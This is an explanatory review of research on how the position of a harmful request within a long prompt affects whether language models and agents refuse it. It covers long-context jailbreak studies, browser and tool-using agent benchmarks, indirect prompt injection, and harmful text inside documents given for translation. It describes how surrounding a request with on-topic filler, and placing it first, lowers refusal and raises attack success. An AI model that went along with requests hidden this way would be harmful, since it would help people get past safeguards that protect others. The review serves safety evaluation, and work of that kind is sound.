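# How the position of a harmful request in a long input affects refusal

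## What is the lost-in-the-middle pattern, and what would it predict for refusals?

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse some requests. A model will normally refuse to help a user poison a neighbour, for example. Models refuse less reliably when the same request is surrounded by pages of harmless text, and its position in that text can affect whether they refuse.

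Models tend to find a fact in a long input more often when it is near the start or the end than when it is in the middle. Researchers call this U-shaped pattern "lost in the middle". A model that overlooks facts in the middle might also overlook harmful requests there, and so refuse them least often. This is only a guess, because refusing a request is a different task from finding a fact, and the harmful text in a long input is often not a request from the user.

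### How a long prompt reaches the model

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, a specifications page from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, lists a window of 1 million tokens, or about 1,500 A4 pages, for that OpenAI model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* documentation lists the same figure for its model. A thirty-token harmful request can be a tiny part of an input that size.

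The software around the model wraps the user's text in a chat template, a set of fixed marker tokens that separate the user's message from the model's answer. A long prompt containing a request therefore reaches the model as one sequence of tokens: an opening marker, filler (the harmless text around the request), the request, more filler, and the markers that close the user's turn and open the model's. The model starts its answer right after the last marker and writes it one token at a time, with each token depending on everything before it.

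Most chat models are causal decoders, so they process each token using earlier tokens but never later ones. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) explains that text after a request therefore cannot change how the model represents the request's tokens, but it can change the model's internal state at the point where the answer starts, which is where a refusal normally has to begin. Filler before the request can affect both. Moving a request from the end of a long prompt to the start therefore both removes the text before it and puts thousands of tokens between it and the answer.

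Models learn refusal late in training. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method as fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) on harmful queries paired with refusals. The model learns which features of the wording go with a refusal. Some of those features are harmless, so the model also refuses innocent questions that resemble the harmful ones. It learns something closer to an association than a rule, and that association may weaken when the input looks unlike the training examples.

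The examples in common safety training sets are short, so long inputs do look unlike them. In *LongSafety*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) mixed two such sets with general training data for long inputs, which brought limited gains on their test of safety in long inputs. Training on long safety examples, averaging 40,900 tokens, did better. The gain shrank when they removed the long texts from these examples and kept only the questions and answers, so the benefit did not come only from the topics covered. However, their test was multiple choice, and a model that can pick out a safe answer may still write an unsafe one.

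Safety tests have had the same bias towards short prompts. Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LongSafety*, a separate project with the same name, point out that earlier benchmarks typically send a single query of at most a few hundred words. They paired 1,543 risky instructions with related web texts averaging 5,424 words. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, responded safely to 74.2% of the instructions alone and to 13.4% with the texts attached. For Claude-3.5-haiku, the figures were 89.9% and 77.7%. Length does not explain all of these drops. Lu and colleagues counted a long case as safe only if the model answered safely both with the instruction before the text and with it after. The texts were also about the same sensitive subjects as the instructions.

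### What counts as a refusal

Studies of position describe a passage's location by its depth, from 0% at the start of the input to 100% at the end. A request with 5,000 tokens of filler before it and 15,000 after it is at a depth of 25%. Depth alone does not determine how far the request is from the answer. At a depth of 25%, that distance is about 15,000 tokens in a 20,000-token prompt and about 750,000 tokens in a million-token prompt.

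The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines, and the non-refusal rate is whatever remains:

non-refusal rate = 1 − refusal rate

In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) compute the refusal rate by checking whether each answer opens with one of a list of stock refusal phrases. They also report the attack success rate, the share of answers that a trained classifier judges to fulfil the harmful goal, and the two rates can differ widely.

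Suppose the filler is a long history of locks, and halfway through it the user asks how to break into a neighbour's house. The model replies with a summary of the history. The reply contains no refusal phrase, so it counts as a non-refusal, but it contains nothing harmful either. If, across 100 such prompts, 40 replies open with a refusal, 35 summarise the filler and 25 give real help with the break-in, the non-refusal rate is 60% and the attack success rate is 25%.

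If the request is moved to a place where the model overlooks it more often, the split might become 20 refusals, 70 summaries and 10 harmful answers. Non-refusal would have risen to 80% and attack success would have fallen to 10%. Someone who saw only the non-refusal rate would conclude that the model had become less safe, while someone who saw only the attack success rate would conclude that it had become safer. Shah and colleagues report a real case of this, a middle region where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had both its highest non-refusal rate and its lowest attack success rate.

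Whether a response counts as a refusal depends on who or what labels it. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) instructed human raters to label as a refusal any response that dwells on risks or ethics and offers off-target advice without addressing the request. Such a response may contain no stock refusal phrases, in which case a phrase-matching program would label it a non-refusal. The raters were judging harmless questions that look harmful, but the same ambiguity applies to harmful ones. Harm can also be misjudged when the input includes documents. Lu and colleagues describe an answer that repeats attack methods from the supplied text to explain how to defend against them. The answer is safe, but a judge that understands the text poorly will mark it unsafe.

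A single reported refusal rate can mix three layers, which *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) separates: a classifier at the provider that stops the request, the refusal that the model itself writes, and a filter on the finished output. On one set of 97 harmful prompts, the provider's classifier stopped 18.6% of those sent to Opus 5, an Anthropic model, before or during generation. A position effect in a commercial product could therefore come mostly from the classifier rather than the model. For agents, meaning models that act through tools such as a browser, refusals can come straight after the task description or after some tool calls, when the agent has already done part of the work. Both count as refusals, but *When Refusals Fail* (2025) distinguishes them and found that long inputs raised the share of late refusals, especially for Grok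 4 Fast.

Guard models need a different measure. A guard model does not answer requests; it labels inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. Its unsafe recall is the share of truly unsafe items that it labels unsafe:

unsafe recall = unsafe items flagged ÷ all unsafe items

A guard that flags 170 of 200 unsafe documents has an unsafe recall of 85%. Unsafe recall doesn't count false alarms, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100%.

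### Four roles for harmful text

Most of these measures assume that the harmful text is something the user asks for, but a long input can contain harmful text for other reasons. If a large archive of emails includes one harmful passage, for example, the right behaviour depends on why the passage is there.

| Role of the harmful text | Example | Right behaviour | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operative request | The user pastes the archive and, among the emails, asks for a letter that threatens a witness | Refuse | Refusal rate, attack success rate |
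| Material to process | The user asks for a summary of the archive, which happens to contain a threatening letter | Usually do the task, with care over what the summary repeats | Share of safe responses |
| Planted instruction | A stranger's email in the archive tells the assistant to send the user's files elsewhere | Ignore it and finish the user's task | Attack success rate |
| Object of detection | A guard model reads the archive to decide whether it is safe | Label it unsafe | Unsafe recall |

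The operative request is the instruction the model is meant to carry out, as distinct from the text around it. A planted instruction, which researchers also call indirect prompt injection, comes from a third party and has no authority, whatever its wording. The boundaries are not always sharp. When a user asks for a translation of a dangerous manual, the request itself looks harmless and all the harm is in the manual. Huang and colleagues sort their cases by whether the harm is in the question, in part of the surrounding text, or in all of that text. Their scheme is useful for building training data but does little to identify whose instruction the model should follow.

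A model that refuses to summarise the archive because of one nasty letter has failed at its task, but writing the threatening letter is a more serious failure. Combining both failures in one curve of "refusal by depth" would make the curve very hard to interpret.

### The original finding

The U-shaped curve comes from retrieval research that did not involve harmful requests. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models two tasks in which success depended on one piece of the input.

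In the multi-document task, the model saw a question together with 10, 20 or 30 passages from Wikipedia, each at most 100 tokens long. Exactly one passage contained the answer. The others were distractors that a search system had ranked as most relevant to the question but that did not answer it. Liu and colleagues moved the answering passage through the list, left everything else alone, and counted an output as correct if an accepted answer appeared in it. They used about 2,700 questions for each length. These are some of the scores with 20 passages:

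| Model | Answer in 1st passage | Answer in 10th | Answer in 20th |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8% | 53.8% | 63.2% |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9% | 56.8% | 60.1% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7% | 52.2% | 56.3% |
| LongChat-13B (16K) | 68.6% | 55.3% | 55.0% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo shows the lost-in-the-middle pattern. Its score was lowest when the passage containing the answer came tenth, slightly below the 56.1% it scored when answering from memory with no passages.

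The other models in the table show a less clear U. Claude-1.3's score varied by only about four points across all the positions tested. LongChat did better when the answer came first but hardly any better when it came last, so its curve is closer to a slope than a U. Researchers call an advantage for early text primacy and an advantage for late text recency, and a U needs both. The mix of primacy and recency already differed between models in 2023.

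The key-value task removed almost all natural language. The model received a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers, then one key, and had to return the matching value. Claude-1.3 was close to perfect at every length. Most other models did best when the matching pair was at the start or end of the list and worst when it was in the middle. With 300 pairs, roughly 15,000 tokens, GPT-3.5-Turbo (16K) scored as low as 45.6%. When Liu and colleagues put the key both before and after the list, the same model scored 100%. This change made little difference to the multi-document task.

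Several checks suggested that the pattern was not an artifact of the experimental set-up. It remained when random distractors replaced closely related ones, and it appeared in GPT-4, though with higher accuracy. MPT-30B showed it both before and after instruction tuning. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026), a later theoretical account, attributes the U-shaped pattern to the architecture, before any training.

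In Liu's design, the question always came at the end, just before the answer, and only the evidence moved. This matters for refusal because when the harmful text is the request the model is asked to carry out, changing its position moves the instruction itself. The closest match to Liu's design is a test that gives a guard model a fixed task and places a harmful passage at varying depths.

### How far the pattern holds in newer models

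The curve has become much flatter on the original kind of task. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, rebuilt the 20-document test with 500 questions in each of four languages and put the document containing the answer in the first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or twentieth position. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 6.8 for the very small Qwen3-1.7B. The gap had been 22 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023.

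Li and colleagues still find a U shape in most of the curves. But the sampling error on a score from 500 questions is around two points, so for the largest models in English the remaining dip could be mostly noise. The gaps were often wider in other languages, reaching 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic. Models that write out a long chain of reasoning before answering scored more evenly across positions. I would not read the fall from 22 points to 2 as an exact measure of progress since 2023, because the questions differ and the distractors were random documents, which are easier to rule out.

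Twenty short documents also fill very little of a modern window. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, measured length as a share of each model's window and tested six open models with windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. They placed the relevant text first, in the middle or last, and defined the biases by simple subtraction:

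primacy = accuracy at first position − accuracy at middle position

recency = accuracy at last position − accuracy at middle position

The lost-in-the-middle effect exists when primacy and recency are both above zero, and its strength is their sum. For GPT-3.5-Turbo in the table above, primacy is 22.0 points and recency is 9.4, for a total of 31.4. Veseli and colleagues found the effect strongest when the input filled up to half of the context window. In longer inputs, primacy weakened while recency persisted, until accuracy rose as the relevant text came closer to the end.

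This could explain why some tests with very long inputs found no U. But Liu's figures fit the rule badly. Twenty passages came to about 2,950 tokens, which filled over 70% of the standard GPT-3.5-Turbo's window and less than a fifth of the 16K version's. Under the rule, the standard version should have lost much of its primacy, but the two versions scored within 0.3 points of each other at every position. Veseli and colleagues suspect that the U comes partly from training on mostly short texts. If so, the advertised size of the window may predict the U poorly.

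Models can do much worse when the task itself is moved to the middle of a long input. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, put a school maths problem either at the end or in the middle. At 64,000 tokens, with other maths problems and their worked solutions as filler, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems at the end and 8% in the middle. Under the same conditions, three of four newer models stayed within 6 points of their end score. When the filler consisted of unanswered maths problems, all four did worse in the middle, by 16 to 56 points depending on model and input length.

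The errors help explain the drop in the middle, because the models had often solved the wrong problem. Among the five older models, 76% of wrong answers in the middle matched the correct answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22% at the end. When the filler was neutral prose, most of the drop disappeared, except in one small model. Each score rests on only 50 problems, so the margin of error is about 14 points either way, but the largest drops are much bigger than that. Zhang and colleagues did not test the start, so their results don't show whether accuracy follows a U shape or is simply higher at the end.

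This experiment is probably the more relevant one for refusal, since the model has to identify which piece of text is its instruction. It suggests that a model can easily miss a request in the middle when other possible requests surround it, but is much less likely to miss it when the surrounding text is ordinary prose.

Long inputs remain difficult in other ways. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6, among others, on inputs of 128,000 tokens and more. Several did well on the simpler versions of the tasks, but all scored much lower as the tasks became harder. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reviews earlier work and finds that the shape of position bias varies with the model, the length and the task. The bias becomes marginal in some practical retrieval systems,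 where misleading passages also appear in the favoured positions at the start and end of the input.

### What each hypothesis predicts for refusal

Veseli's two subtractions can be applied to refusal, with refusal rate in place of accuracy. Four simple curves then correspond to four hypotheses about a harmful operative request.

| Hypothesis | Refusal at 0% depth | At 50% | At 100% | Start minus middle | End minus middle |
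|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost in the middle | High | Lowest | High | Positive | Positive |
| Recency | Lowest | Medium | Highest | Negative | Positive |
| Primacy | Highest | Medium | Lowest | Positive | Negative |
| No position effect | Same | Same | Same | About zero | About zero |

A test needs to place the harmful request at a minimum of three depths to distinguish a U-shaped pattern from a flat line or a recency effect. If it uses only the start and end, a symmetrical U looks the same as a flat line, and if it uses only the middle and end, a U looks the same as a recency effect.

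Refusals should follow the U-shaped curve if a model has to find the harmful text before it can refuse, just as it has to find a fact before it can answer a question about it. Veseli and colleagues offer some support for this. In their tests, most of the position bias in reasoning disappeared once they looked only at cases where the model had retrieved the relevant fact. If refusal depends on retrieval in the same way, the U should be clear in small models and faint in large ones, and it should tilt in favour of text near the end as the input nears the limit of the context window. A 20,000-token prompt fills about 16% of a 128,000-token window, well inside the range where they found a U.

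This hypothesis has two versions, which differ on whether a harmful request is more likely to succeed in the middle of the input. If the model misses the request altogether, it will neither refuse nor help, so non-refusals will peak in the middle while attack success dips. If the model takes in enough of the request to carry it out but not enough to trigger a refusal, non-refusals and attack success will both peak there.

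If refusal depends on how close the request is to the start of the answer, models should show a recency effect, refusing more often the later the request appears. Shah and colleagues suggest that this comes from training data, where a refusal typically follows a harmful request immediately. A request at the end of a long prompt still fits that pattern, but one at the start, followed by 20,000 tokens of innocent text, does not. Attack success should therefore fall as the request moves later, as long as the model can still follow an early request. Since large models are now good at long-range retrieval, a model could in principle retrieve an early request perfectly and still fail to refuse it.

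The argument for primacy starts with causal attention. When a harmful request comes first, the model can attend to it while processing all the later filler, and might treat the whole input as suspicious. Liu and colleagues obtained perfect key-value scores by putting the key both before and after the list, which shows that an early instruction can improve the processing of what follows, but not that it would make a refusal more likely.

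A developer would want the flat line, provided the refusal rate is high. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests at every depth and a model that refuses 15% at every depth both show no effect of position. The drop that Lu and colleagues found between short and long inputs is compatible with any of the four curves, because it concerns the overall level of refusal, not how refusal varies with depth.

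Overlooking the middle has different consequences for the other roles. A guard model that does so will have its lowest unsafe recall there and will let harmful documents through. An assistant that overlooks an instruction planted in the middle behaves correctly, but only because it missed the instruction, and attack success will be highest at the edges. When the input is material to process, leaving a harmful passage out of a summary may make the output safer but less useful as a summary.

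## Is a direct harmful request refused more often at the start or the end of a long prompt?

Shah and colleagues ran the closest test of these predictions, placing harmful requests at different positions in a long prompt and recording how two small open models responded. Both models refused more often when the request came at the end than at the start. When it came in the middle, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused at a rate between its start and end rates, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused less often than at either end. Results for agents are harder to reconcile, and there is less evidence on newer models.

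### Moving a request through a 20,000-token prompt

Shah and colleagues used 80 requests from HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful tasks in areas such as cybercrime, misinformation and copyright violation. Each prompt contained one request and enough harmless text on the same subject to bring the total to about 20,000 tokens, or some 30 A4 pages. This text did not contain the answer to the request. The request was harmful wherever it appeared in the prompt, so the right response was always to refuse.

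In the paper's main experiment, the request always came first and the filler after it grew longer. Llama's attack success rate rose from 23.7% with no filler to 58.8% with long filler, Qwen's from 23.7% to 42.5%, and that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from 23% to 29%. Adding filler both lengthened the prompt and moved the request further from the answer, so either change could explain the rise. The position test separates the two by keeping the prompt length fixed and changing only where the request appears.

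| Model and measure | Request at the start | Request at 25–50% depth | Request at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusals | Fewest | In between | Most |
| Llama-3.1-8B, attack success | Highest | In between | Lowest |
| Qwen2.5-7B, refusals | In between | Fewest | Most |
| Qwen2.5-7B, attack success | Highest | Lowest | In between |

Shah and colleagues plot these results as curves and describe their shapes, but do not list a value for each depth. The ranking of the positions is therefore clearer than the size of the differences between their results.

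Llama's results match the recency hypothesis. The model refused requests least often when they were at the start of the prompt. If it had found text at the start about as easily as text at the end, and refused whenever it found the request, it should have refused early and late requests about equally often. Attack success was also highest at the start, which means Llama often found the early request and carried it out instead of refusing.

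Veseli and colleagues found that retrieval was more accurate at the start and end of a prompt than in the middle, even when prompts filled as small a share of the context window as the ones here. This makes it less likely that Llama's refusals lack the same U-shaped pattern just because the prompts were short relative to its window.

Llama refused most often when the harmful request was at the end of the prompt, which shows that it detected late requests. This counts against an explanation Shah and colleagues suggest at one point, that attack success is low at the end because models give late instructions a lower priority. If Llama had ignored late requests, it would have written something else, such as a summary of the filler, and its non-refusal rate would have stayed high.

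### Overlooked requests in the middle

Qwen's refusals do form a U, with the low point at depths of roughly 25% to 50%. Its attack success was lowest in the same region. This fits the version of the lost-in-the-middle hypothesis in which the model misses the request altogether and so neither refuses nor helps. Breaking attack success into two factors makes the reasoning easier to follow:

attack success rate = non-refusal rate × share of non-refusals that are harmful

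The equation holds as long as no answer that opens with a refusal then gives harmful help. Qwen refused less often when the request was in the middle of the prompt than when it was at the start, yet its attack success was lower, so a smaller share of its non-refusals must have given the harmful help the user asked for. One would expect this if the model had lost track of the request.

Qwen therefore seems to show two effects. It has trouble finding a request in the middle of the prompt, which lowers both refusals and harmful answers. Like Llama, it also refuses less often when the request is at the start than at the end, even though it can find the request in both places. Unlike the first effect, this difference doesn't resemble the retrieval curve, and it leads to more harmful answers.

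As a prompt grows, a model may refuse less often but also become less able to carry out the request. With longer filler, Mistral-7B-v0.3, another small open model, refused less often, but its attack success fell from 58% to 54.5%. Shah and colleagues attribute the drop to this loss of ability. They give no position curves for Mistral or for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

These results come from only two models and 80 requests. If each request ran once, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Comparisons between depths are more precise than that because they use the same requests, and chance alone would seldom produce a steady fall in both of Llama's measures. Qwen's dip covers only part of the range, so chance could more easily explain some of it.

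The position curves all come from on-topic filler, and the gap between start and end could be smaller when the filler is unrelated to the request. In a separate comparison on Llama, on-topic filler raised attack success much more than random web-page code did. The words that introduced the request also changed slightly with its position.

Models do not always refuse a late request, either. Shah and colleagues contrast their result with the cognitive overload attack, an earlier jailbreak that puts the harmful request after a series of demanding tasks. That attack gives the model work to do before the request, while their prompts only give it text to read. Their result applies to plainly worded requests surrounded by harmless text, and may not hold for other kinds of long prompt.

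### A browser agent with its goal first or last

A browser agent receives a long prompt even when nobody adds filler. Before each action, the software gives the model general instructions, its goal, a list of permitted actions, a text version of the current web page, a record of its previous actions and a worked example. The goal can come near the start of the prompt or at the end.

Shah and colleagues compared putting the harmful goal at the start and at the end of the prompt in an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. They used BrowserART, a test suite that adapts harmful tasks from HarmBench and similar sources for agents that operate a web browser. The agent carried out more of the harmful tasks when the goal came first. This held both when they asked for the task directly and when they used several known jailbreak techniques, including rewrites by people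 and computer-optimised strings of characters designed to defeat refusals.

The BrowserART figures give attack success rates but not separate refusal rates. The higher success rate with the goal first probably reflects fewer refusals. The agent might instead have refused equally often in both arrangements and worked better with the goal first, but that seems unlikely, since a goal at the end is right next to the point where the model chooses its action, and agents in other tests have worked better with the task near the end.

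Either a recency effect or a U-shaped effect could still explain the result, because the goal was never placed in the middle. The front position was also not quite at 0% depth, because general instructions came before the goal. The text after the goal included the web page and the permitted actions, which the agent needed to do its task. An ordinary user's pasted documents might affect the model differently.

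### Filler before or after an agent's task

*When Refusals Fail*, another test of agents, at first seems to show the reverse. It used AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks, such as fraud and disinformation, that agents carry out with simulated tools. The public test set has 44 distinct tasks. The researchers chose the easiest version of each, with detailed instructions and a hint about which tool to use first, so that failures would mostly reflect the added text and not the task's difficulty.

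They then added filler either before or after the task. Filler before the task went between it and the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, so the task stayed close to the answer. Filler after the task separated it from the answer by up to 200,000 tokens, ten times the length of the prompts in the HarmBench position test.

The comparison used GPT-4.1-nano, a very small OpenAI model, and Grok 4 Fast, from xAI, with random tokens as filler before or after the task. Both agents got worse at the harmful tasks as the filler grew, and the decline was faster when the filler came after the task. They therefore did less harm when the task came early, unlike the browser agent, which did more.

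The conflict may be only apparent, because *When Refusals Fail* uses a harm score, which rates from 0 to 1 how much of the harmful task the agent completes. An agent can score zero by refusing immediately or by trying to help and failing. The paper gives no refusal rates by position in its main text or appendices, so its before-and-after comparison cannot show whether agents refused early tasks more often or just made more mistakes on them.

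Mistakes probably account for much of the difference. Long random filler after the task also lowered scores on benign tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero at 200,000 tokens. The BrowserART prompts had no such filler, so GPT-4o may well have remained competent in both arrangements. Testing benign tasks in both arrangements would have helped to separate loss of ability from refusal, but the published comparison covers only harmful tasks.

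### How refusal changed as the filler grew

The same project does report refusal rates by prompt length, but only for prompts with the filler after the task, so a longer prompt also puts the task farther from the answer.

| Agent model | Refusal with no filler | Change with random filler after the task | Work on benign tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | About 5% | Rose to nearly 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell by half |
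| Grok 4 Fast | About 80% | Fell to between 10% and 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Low | Dipped slightly up to 50,000 tokens, then jumped near the window's limit | Fell by about 10 points |
| GPT-5 | Very high | Did not fall, in tests of up to 150,000 tokens | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest tested |

The range for Grok 4 Fast reflects a disagreement within *When Refusals Fail*. The abstract reports that the agent's refusal rate fell from about 80% to about 10% at 200,000 tokens, but the results section describes the rate at that length as half its starting level, which would be about 40%.

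As the filler grew, refusals clearly fell only in Grok 4 Fast. They rose in GPT-4.1-nano, hardly changed in GPT-5, and showed a mixed pattern in DeepSeek-V3.1. This is the best evidence against treating the recency effect as a general law of refusal, because refusals should have fallen in every model if only distance from the answer mattered.

This is not very strong evidence, though, because random tokens make an odd prompt. The researchers suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals. A model given 200,000 tokens of nonsense may refuse because it can't work out what to do. GPT-4.1-nano's results are compatible with this explanation. Its refusals increased over the same prompt lengths at which its performance on harmless tasks declined, although it refused less at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000 while its performance kept declining. Grok 4 Fast also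 refused some harmless tasks.

The fall in Grok's refusals is also less alarming because, by 200,000 tokens, the agent could no longer complete even benign tasks, so fewer refusals did not lead to more harm. Qwen similarly refused less often but accomplished less when the request was in the middle of the HarmBench prompts. The causes may be quite different, since Grok's decline came with the length of the input and Qwen's with the position of the request.

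Two features of the set-up limit comparisons between the models. The researchers used GPT-4.1-nano to label refusals for three of the four models. It tended to miss GPT-5's refusals, which often offered a harmless alternative, so they used GPT-4o with stricter instructions for that model. They also accessed the models through commercial services, whose own safety filters, if any, may have affected the refusal rates.

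### Ordinary work before a harmful request

Text before a request may affect refusal differently from text after it. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng tested seven models from four families, varying how many ordinary tasks, up to 20, an agent completed before it encountered a safety threat. The agents were least safe at the start of a session, and their safety improved by 9% to 52% as the number of earlier tasks increased.

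This experiment changes the length of the history before the threat, so it does not compare positions within a prompt of fixed length. It does show that a longer input is not always less safe, because the agents did not become less safe as their sessions went on. However, the history consisted of the agent's own completed work, which could influence a model in ways that pages of pasted text would not.

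Shah and colleagues report a less reassuring result for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. In initial experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether agents pursue harmful side tasks, o3 refused a harmful task when asked directly but was more likely to comply when the same request was embedded in a long history of many turns. They give no rates. The result may differ from that of the cold-start experiment because the threat came after the history in that experiment but inside it in the o3 experiment. The tasks and models also differed, so this is only a guess.

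### Newer models

Some more recent models are much better at handling an explicit harmful request in a long text. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. As a control for their main experiment, they inserted a harmful request, word for word, at a random point in a book's text. They then asked the model, in a neutral question at the end of the prompt, to use the inserted material. On average, 96% of answers were safe at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000, compared with 100% without the book text.

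These are the results for some of the models, each with 100 requests:

| Model | Safe answers, 16,000 tokens | Safe answers, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 55% |

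Gemini 3 Flash accounts for much of the fall in the average. The other 14 models average 97% at 64,000 tokens. Gemini 3 Flash also did far worse at both lengths than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a newer model is not necessarily safer.

Fu and colleagues counted an answer as unsafe only when an automated judge gave it the highest possible score for fulfilling the harmful request, so safe answers included partial help and answers that missed the request, as well as refusals. They also ran a harmless version of the test on GPT-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, which handled 90% of the inserted requests correctly at 16,000 tokens and 75% at 64,000. The model's 99% safety score on the harmful version at 64,000 tokens could therefore include a fair number of requests that it failed to follow rather than refused.

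The source of the requests does not seem to explain the high scores. Most of this work used AdvBench, an older collection of harmful requests, but Fu and colleagues repeated it with 100 requests from HarmBench on two open models from OpenAI. At least 88% of the answers to explicit requests were safe at every length. The filler and the prompt format differ more from those in the earlier position test. The surrounding book text was unrelated to the request, and the model always read the neutral question last, so the harmful text was partly a request and partly material that the question referred to.

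Random placement also hides any effect of depth. A model with 95% safe answers overall might have failed 5% of the time at every depth, or 15% of the time in the middle third of the book and never elsewhere. Even a perfect score does not rule out a position effect, because only about 33 of the 100 requests would have fallen in each third. A model that failed 9% of the time in one third would still have about a one in twenty chance of answering all 33 requests there safely. Gemini 3 Flash gave 45 unsafe answers at 64,000 tokens, enough for a position effect to show up clearly, but Fu and colleagues did not break down the results for complete requests by depth.

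The researchers tested position in one model, GPT-oss-120b, using requests split into pieces. They placed the pieces near the start, in the early middle, in the late middle or near the end, while keeping the closing question in the same place. The share of safe answers changed little between positions, with no marked dip in the middle. This is close to what the no-effect hypothesis predicts, though the share was mediocre throughout. When the researchers scattered the pieces through a 16,000-token prompt, the model gave safe answers only 48% to 67% of the time, depending on how they had divided the request.

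GPT-oss-120b's flat line is compatible with Llama's slope, because only the HarmBench test moved the instruction and so changed its distance from the answer. In the GPT-oss-120b test, the instruction stayed in place, and the model had to combine several passages to recognise a harmful aim. The flat result suggests that harmful material can have much the same effect wherever it appears, as long as the question comes last. It doesn't show how GPT-oss-120b would respond to a complete request at the start followed only by filler.

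### Would the dip in the middle survive in better models?

Qwen produced few harmful answers to requests in the middle of the prompt, apparently because it missed them. A model that finds text equally well at every depth would not have this accidental protection. Retrieval tests suggest which models these might be. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 extracted stated facts almost perfectly at all depths. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on questions that required an inference fell to nearly 50% in the middle and recovered towards the end.

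Haiku 4.5 nevertheless had a perfect safety score for complete requests at both 16,000 and 64,000 tokens. A model can thus be unreliable with facts in the middle of a text without giving harmful answers to requests there. Haiku may recognise harmful requests more easily than it can reason from scattered facts, or it may have missed some of the requests, and the safety score does not distinguish between these explanations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose retrieval barely varied with depth, gave unsafe answers to about one request in ten. Better retrieval therefore does not guarantee refusal, but the two models also had different safety training, so the comparison can't show that retrieval caused the difference in safety.

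If Qwen's dip comes from overlooked requests, attack success in the middle should rise as models get better at finding text, until it lies between the levels at the start and the end, as it already did for Llama. The U shape in Qwen's refusals should also disappear, because a model that finds the request in the middle can refuse it. Neither change would remove the difference between the start and the end.

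Only the experiment on Llama and Qwen, both 2024 models, moved a complete harmful request through several depths and measured both refusal and attack success. The tests of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 placed requests at random depths and stopped at 64,000 tokens, about 6% of the million-token windows of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5. These tests do not show whether those newer models would refuse a harmful request at the start of a million-token prompt as readily as one at the end.

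A direct test on a current model would repeat the Llama and Qwen experiment with much longer prompts. It would also need harmless requests at the same positions, to measure how often the model misses an instruction at each one. Without that control, a lower refusal rate in the middle could mean that the model failed to recognise the harm or that it missed the request.

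## What happens when the harmful text sits inside a document the model is asked to process?

A user may ask for something harmless, such as a translation or a summary, and supply a document that contains hate speech or instructions for making a weapon. The request itself gives no sign of the harmful content, so the model has to detect it while working on the task and then either stop or continue.

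Moving a harmful passage within a document is also a cleaner experiment than moving the user's request, because the instruction stays in place, as in the original lost-in-the-middle test. In the one published experiment of this kind, four of six older models gave harmful translations most often when the passage was in the middle. The other two gave fewer harmful translations when the passage was in the middle than when it came first, because they left it out of the translation.

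### Should a model refuse to translate a harmful document?

Chu, Qu and colleagues, who ran that experiment, think the model should refuse (*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, 2026). They compare it to a professional translator, whose code of ethics requires refusing material that could harm the public interest. They also cite a Massachusetts man whose conviction for supporting al-Qaeda rested partly on translating extremist books and videos. A translation can itself do harm by bringing a text to people who could not read the original.

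Other researchers count the same refusals as errors. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) treats translation as a legitimate task even when the text is a question about making a toxic gas. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) looks at models that rewrite hate speech in inoffensive language. That task requires toxic input, so the presence of such input alone cannot justify a refusal.

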